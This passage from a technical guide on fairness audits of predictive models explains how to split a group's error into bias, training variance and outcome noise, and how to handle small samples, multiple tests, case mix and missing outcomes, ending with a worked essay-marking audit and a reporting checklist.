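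Most of the fall from 17% to 8% comes from leaving out difficult cases. About 22% of people had a self-consistency below 0.75. If the ensemble had classified them too, with an error of 40%, its overall error would have been about 15%. Whether abstaining improves on this depends on who decides instead. If human reviewers misclassified 30% of these people, the overall error would be about 13%, but if they misclassified 45%, it would be about 16%.

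Abstention rates can also differ between groups. On Adult, the basic version abstained for 28% of men and 11% of women. On COMPAS, the rates differed little by race, but it abstained for about half of the defendants, and a court would have to decide those cases some other way. The second version abstained less often and more evenly. Cooper and colleagues argue that uneven abstention can be better than giving one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions.

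Referral to a human reviewer helps people if the reviewer looks carefully at new evidence, but it is a burden if it only delays a loan or a release from custody. It also doesn't help people when the models agree on a wrong prediction. Builders who use abstention should therefore report each group's abstention rate, the models' error on the people they classify, and the reviewers' error on the rest.

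### Costs, and how to check that a remedy worked

Collecting data is usually the slowest remedy, and Rolf and colleagues warn that targeting a group can subject its members to surveillance or bypass their consent. A stronger penalty takes almost no extra computation, but it adds bias for small groups. Abstention requires trained reviewers for as long as the model is in use.

An ensemble of M separate models takes about M times as much computation to train and run as a single model. Rystrøm and colleagues avoid most of this by sharing one pretrained network among all the members and training only separate final layers, so predictions take about as long as with a single model. But models that share most of their parts probably have more errors in common, so averaging them may reduce variance less.

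To check a remedy, the builders should repeat the bootstrap procedure with the remedy in place and remeasure the group's training variance. For an ensemble, they must train a whole new ensemble on each resample and compare the ensembles' predictions for the same people. Twenty ensembles of ten models require 200 training runs. Disagreement among the members of one ensemble doesn't measure the ensemble's training variance, because averaging removes much of that disagreement from the final prediction.

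The builders should compare the group's total error as well as its variance. Suppose a stronger penalty reduces the training variance from 10 to 4 but raises the squared error of the averaged prediction from 15 to 20. The total falls only from 25 to 24, because the added bias offsets most of the reduction in variance. If the model can abstain, they should also check how often retraining the ensemble moves the same person between a prediction and a referral.

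A team that has checked how much its predictions vary between models needs to repeat the check if it later adds a fairness correction. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023) applied fairness corrections to random forests that predicted students' performance. For many students whose predictions had not varied at all between models, the models' scores then had a standard deviation of about 0.15.

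## Checking whether an audit can support the split

Many auditors lack the access or the data to tell the parts of a group's error apart.

### What each level of access allows

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can separate |
|---|---|
| Predictions and outcomes | Mean error and spread of errors |
| Permission to run the model repeatedly | Also answer variance |
| Training data and code, and the means to retrain | Also training variance |
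| Repeated measurements of the outcome | Also outcome noise |

The table omits the model's weights because they describe one trained model, while training variance depends on the other models that training could have produced. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses "white-box" for access to weights and other internals, and "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code and documentation. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data as part of white-box access. An auditor with a contract for "white-box access" may therefore be unable to retrain the model, so the contract should list the materials by name.

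Access to the training data and code is not enough to support the split. Cen and Alur (2024) conclude in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model, because one training procedure can produce many different models. An auditor who can only retrain the model learns how much predictions vary across training runs, but not the mean error of the model in use.

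Outside auditors can usually measure the mean error and spread well without seeing the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had neural networks estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions from 4 to 100 queries. With all but the smallest networks, more queries reduced the average error of the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends only on the classifier's outputs, and so do the mean error and spread once the outcomes are known.

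But the auditor has to trust those outputs. In a second experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a different case. Networks given only the predicted classes detected this no better than chance, but detection improved as networks were given more of the model's internals.

Scores are more useful than classes because their errors split more cleanly into bias and variance, and because an audit that uses them can need fewer cases. In one test in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), an auditor needed an average of 2,349 cases to reach a verdict from classes alone, but 708 with the model's raw scores. The score-based audits use the gap in scores as a proxy for the gap in decisions, so the auditor still has to check the decisions.

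### When training variance matters

Training variance measures how much models from the same training procedure differ, so it doesn't show how accurate the deployed model is. If retrained models would give an essay that deserves 60 marks anything from 50 to 70, the deployed model could still happen to give it an accurate mark, such as 61. A school that will use this model once and then discard it needs to know the mean and spread of that model's errors, and can ignore how other versions would have behaved.

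Training variance matters to a school that retrains the model every year, because pupils in different years would get different marks for equally good work. If the training variance is 15 and each version learns from a fresh sample, the difference between two versions' marks for the same essay has a variance of 30, or a standard deviation of about 5.5 marks.

Training variance also matters to someone who contests a decision. If 48 of 100 retrained models would have approved an applicant whom the deployed model rejected, the applicant can argue that the rejection depended on the training sample. That is a good reason for a person to look at the file again, though it doesn't prove the rejection was wrong.

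A vendor's customers can't retrain the model, but they can run the old and new versions on the same fresh cases after each update. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, show that even this comparison can mislead. Suppose the old version finds 50% of true cases in both groups, while the new one finds 50% in the first group and 55% in the second, so the true gap grows from 0 to 5 points. With 2,000 true cases in the first group and 500 in the second, the old version's measured gap averages about 2 points, because chance differences in either direction count as positive gaps. The measured increase therefore averages only about 3 points.

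Averaging over ten reporting periods makes that figure more precise but leaves it at 3. Averaging signed gaps avoids this problem because chance differences in opposite directions cancel. The auditor should report the signed gaps for both versions, along with each group's rates, since a gap can also shrink because results get worse for the better-off group.

### Small groups look biased

The square of a measured mean error is too large on average. If a group's true mean error is m, the variance of its errors is s² and the auditor tests n people, then

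**expected square of the measured mean error = m² + s²/n.**

With 25 people and a standard deviation of 5, the second term is 25/25 = 1, so an auditor would find a squared bias of 1 on average in a group that has none. If the auditor calculates the spread by dividing by n, it averages 24 instead of 25, which is too small by the same amount. The total error is still right on average, but some of the spread is counted as bias, and more so in smaller groups. To correct this, the auditor can subtract s²/n from the squared mean error and add it to the spread, where s² is the variance calculated by dividing by n − 1.

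The correction removes the inflation but not the uncertainty. The standard error of the mean error is s/√n. If the errors are roughly normal, the standard error of their variance is s²√(2/(n − 1)). For a standard deviation of 5:

| People tested | Standard error of the mean error | Squared bias expected when there is none | Standard error of the variance (true value 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
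| 100 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.7 |

Estimating the variance takes a larger sample than estimating the mean, especially when some errors are extreme. The variance estimate has a standard error of about s²√((κ − 1)/n), where κ, the kurtosis, is 3 for normal errors and higher when extreme values are common. With a kurtosis of 9, the standard errors in the last column would double.

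Before the audit, an auditor should work out how small a difference it could detect. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 5 marks, the smallest detectable difference is 1.4 marks in the mean error and about 10 in the variance, which is 40% of the variance of 25.

When the sample is too small, the result depends on what the auditor presumes. Cen and Alur note that an auditor can presume that a model complies until the evidence shows otherwise, or presume the reverse. Under the first presumption, a vendor benefits from supplying little data, because the model then passes by default for a small group. They observe that New York City's law on automated hiring tools doesn't specify which presumption applies.

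Auditors can report a result as "inconclusive" to avoid passing or failing a model for lack of data. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes an audit of software that reviews requests for medical treatment. The auditors set a tolerance of 5 percentage points in advance and treated a group's result as inconclusive if they had less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, cardiac patients aged 80 or over had the highest vulnerability score among 158 subgroups, but the sample was too small to support a conclusion. Of the nine subgroups with a statistically clear difference between the two models being compared, only cardiac patients as a whole had a large enough sample.

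### Many groups, and groups found by search

Chance also inflates measures of how much a model's performance varies across many groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the variance of the groups' measured results is, on average, the true variance between groups plus the average sampling variance. In one of the paper's simulations, a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people. The sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so chance alone gives the groups' measured accuracies a standard deviation of almost 6 percentage points.

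The auditor can correct the estimate by subtracting the average sampling variance across the groups, which for mean errors is the average of s²/n. An ordinary bootstrap interval around the corrected estimate is still wrong, because resampling the test data adds about the same amount of sampling variance again. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice the sampling variance from each bootstrap estimate. When all the groups were equally accurate, the 95% intervals with a single correction never contained the true value of zero, while those with the double correction contained it over 99% of the time. In the Adult census data, the share of high earners the model identified appeared to vary by race and by age when the intervals were uncorrected, but with the double correction the data were compatible with no difference.

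If an auditor tests 20 groups at the 5% level to find which have a problem, and the model treats them all equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% when the tests are independent. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. To limit that share to 10% with 20 groups, the auditor sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with a threshold of 0.005, the second smallest with 0.010, and so on. The auditor then finds the largest p-value below its threshold and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. This procedure is suitable for deciding which groups to investigate. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* treats a false certificate of good performance as more serious than a false flag, so certifying groups requires intervals that hold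 for all of them at once.

If a group was found by searching the data, its mean error needs to be measured again on fresh data. Suppose the true mean error is zero in each of 50 groups of 100 people, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 5 marks. The highest of the 50 measured mean errors will be about 1.1 marks on average. A confidence interval that ignores the search will be centred on this inflated figure and will miss the true value too often. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls this the winner's curse in the context of medical trials, where researchers search for patients who respond unusually to a treatment.

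*Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) searched 1,000 simulated people for such subgroups and then estimated the effects on 500 others. The 95% intervals from those 500 people contained the true effect at least 95% of the time. Intervals that reused the search data were narrower, but they did poorly unless the method shrank its estimates. Reusing the search data poses the same problem for errors found with a tool like FairTree, which Debelak recommends for exploration. If no new data are available, the auditor can search one half of the test set and measure the errors in the other.

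### Case mix and missing outcomes

Large samples don't help if the groups contain different kinds of cases, as with the boys' and girls' essay topics earlier. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 10 on stories and 40 on argumentative essays, whichever group wrote them. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B wrote stories, the error is 16 for group A and 34 for group B, and the whole difference comes from the mix of essay types.

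Pfohl and colleagues control for such differences by reweighting, as in their census comparison. The right variable to hold constant depends on how the groups differ. If people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both groups, and the model ignores group membership, the features explain the gap, so the auditor should hold them constant. If the groups differ only in how common the outcome is, and people with the same outcome have similar features in both groups, the auditor should hold the outcome constant. When the groups differ in more complicated ways, neither adjustment is enough. Reweighting also fails if the groups barely overlap, because there are few comparable people to give more weight to.

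Outcomes may also be missing for reasons related to the error. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital learns whether patients have a disease only if a doctor orders the test. This problem is known as selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses it for models that predict heart problems from electrical recordings of the heart, where the decision to test a patient depends on both the recording and clinical information that the model doesn't have.

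Suppose 20 of 100 patients in a group have a disease, and a model correctly gives every patient a risk of 0.20. Doctors test the 30 who look most ill, and 12 of them have it. Among the tested patients, the mean error is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 and the variance is 0.24. Across all 100 patients, the figures are 0 and 0.16. If doctors test everyone in a second, otherwise identical group, the audit will show gaps in bias and variance that come entirely from the difference in who was tested.

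According to Pfohl and colleagues, this kind of selection does not harm the calibration of an optimal model if it depends only on the features the model uses. If it depends on the outcome, or on unrecorded symptoms related to the outcome, the auditor needs assumptions about how the doctors chose patients. The best check is to test a random sample of the patients the doctors did not choose.

### Splitting the gap by population and outcome

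*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) splits a gap differently, into one part from differences in the two populations' features and another from differences in outcomes among people with the same features. Suppose the model's mean squared error on argumentative essays is 45 in group B instead of 40, and everything else in the essay example stays the same. Group B's error is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 45 = 38, and the gap is 22. Giving group A's pupils group B's mix of essays would raise their error from 16 to 34, so the feature part is 18 and the outcome part is 4.

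The sizes of the two parts depend on which group is the reference, so the auditor should name it. Giving group B's pupils group A's mix would reduce their error from 38 to 17, which makes the population part 21 and the outcome part 1.

An auditor needs features as well as predictions and outcomes to compute this split, but doesn't need to retrain the model. Feng and colleagues also estimate how much individual variables contribute to the differences and give confidence intervals. They suggest that if the population part dominates, the builders can usually retrain the model on data reweighted to match the group. Otherwise, the standard advice is to collect data from the group and recalibrate. If one variable contributes much more than the others, the cause may lie outside the model, such as in how one clinic records diagnoses.

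The population part of 18 shows that group B writes more of the essays with large errors. It doesn't show whether graders disagree about those essays or the model marks them badly, so this analysis doesn't replace the split into bias and variance.

### A worked audit

Suppose a model marks essays from two groups of pupils, and its error has these parts, averaged over retrainings:

| Part of the error | Group A | Group B | Gap | Share of gap |
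|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | 16 | 36 | 20 | 47% |
| Training variance | 4 | 15 | 11 | 26% |
| Local bias | 5 | 13 | 8 | 19% |
| Squared mean error | 0.09 | 4 | 3.91 | 9% |
| Total | 25.09 | 68 | 42.91 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Suppose also that the deployed model is typical and that retraining hardly changes either group's mean error.

An auditor who had only the predictions and outcomes for 400 pupils per group would find mean errors of about −0.3 in group A and −2 in group B, with standard errors of 0.25 and 0.4. Sampling error could easily explain group A's mean error, but not group B's. The spreads would be about 25 and 64. The auditor would conclude that mean error accounts for 9% of the gap and spread for 91%, and could safely recommend adding 2 marks to group B's scores, which reduces its error from 68 to 64.

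A lack of training data can explain at most 11 of the 39 points by which the two groups' spreads differ, because only those 11 come from training variance. If more data removed all of the training variance in both groups and changed nothing else, the spreads would still be 21 and 49.

With only 25 pupils from group B, the mean error would have a standard error of 1.6 marks, so a result of −2 would be compatible with no bias. The uncorrected squared mean error would average 6.6 instead of 4, and the spread of 64 would have a standard error of about 18.

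Permission to query the model adds little in this case. The auditor runs each essay five times and gets the same mark every time, which rules out answer variance but does not explain the 64.

A second human mark for each essay is more informative. If the model reads the whole essay, the auditor can use the graders' disagreement to estimate the outcome noise, which is about 16 in group A and 36 in group B. Almost half of the gap would therefore remain even with a perfect model. The rest of the spread, 9 in group A and 28 in group B, comes from the model.

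For the deployed model alone, local bias and training variance within that 28 do not differ. Both are fixed errors on particular essays, and a good enough correction could remove either. Retraining shows which errors the next version would probably repeat. Using the training data and code, the auditor trains 100 models on resampled data and finds a training variance of about 4 in group A and 15 in group B, which leaves 5 and 13 for local bias.

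For group B, a more stable procedure could remove up to 15 points of error, better features or a more flexible model up to 13, and a constant correction 4. None of these would reduce the error below 36. An auditor with only the first table of predictions would have found the constant correction but could only have guessed at the other two.

The first auditor would get different figures if retraining shifted group B's marks up or down together, as in the earlier example with two kinds of essay. If the group's mean error varied between retrainings with a variance of 3, the squared mean error of a deployed model would average 7 instead of 4, and the spread would average 61 instead of 64.

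### What to report

Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, argue that evaluators should document their choices and the reasons for them, so that others can interpret the results. For an audit that splits a group's error, readers need the following:

1. **Model and access:** the version tested, the date, whether the auditor saw scores or only classes, and whether the auditor ran the model or relied on the vendor's figures.
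2. **Groups:** how the auditor defined and labelled them, and whether they were chosen in advance or found by search. For groups found by search, results from fresh data.
3. **Outcomes:** the number of people in each group, the number with a recorded outcome, and who decided which outcomes to record.
4. **Mean error:** its sign, its unit and an interval for each group.
5. **Spread of errors:** an interval for each group, and a check for a few extreme errors that dominate it.
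6. **Split of the gap:** amounts before percentages, with s²/n subtracted from each squared mean error.
7. **Any other variance:** what the auditor varied (training sample, random seed or repeated answers) and how many times.
8. **Outcome noise:** how the auditor estimated it. Without an estimate, noise and local bias belong in one combined figure.
9. **Case mix:** the gap before and after adjustment, and the variables held constant.
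10. **Power:** the smallest difference the audit could reliably detect in each group, with "inconclusive" for groups where that exceeds the tolerance.
11. **Multiple tests:** the number of groups tested, including those without a significant result, and the correction used.
12. **Expiry:** the events that require a new audit, such as retraining, a vendor's update or a change in who uses the model.
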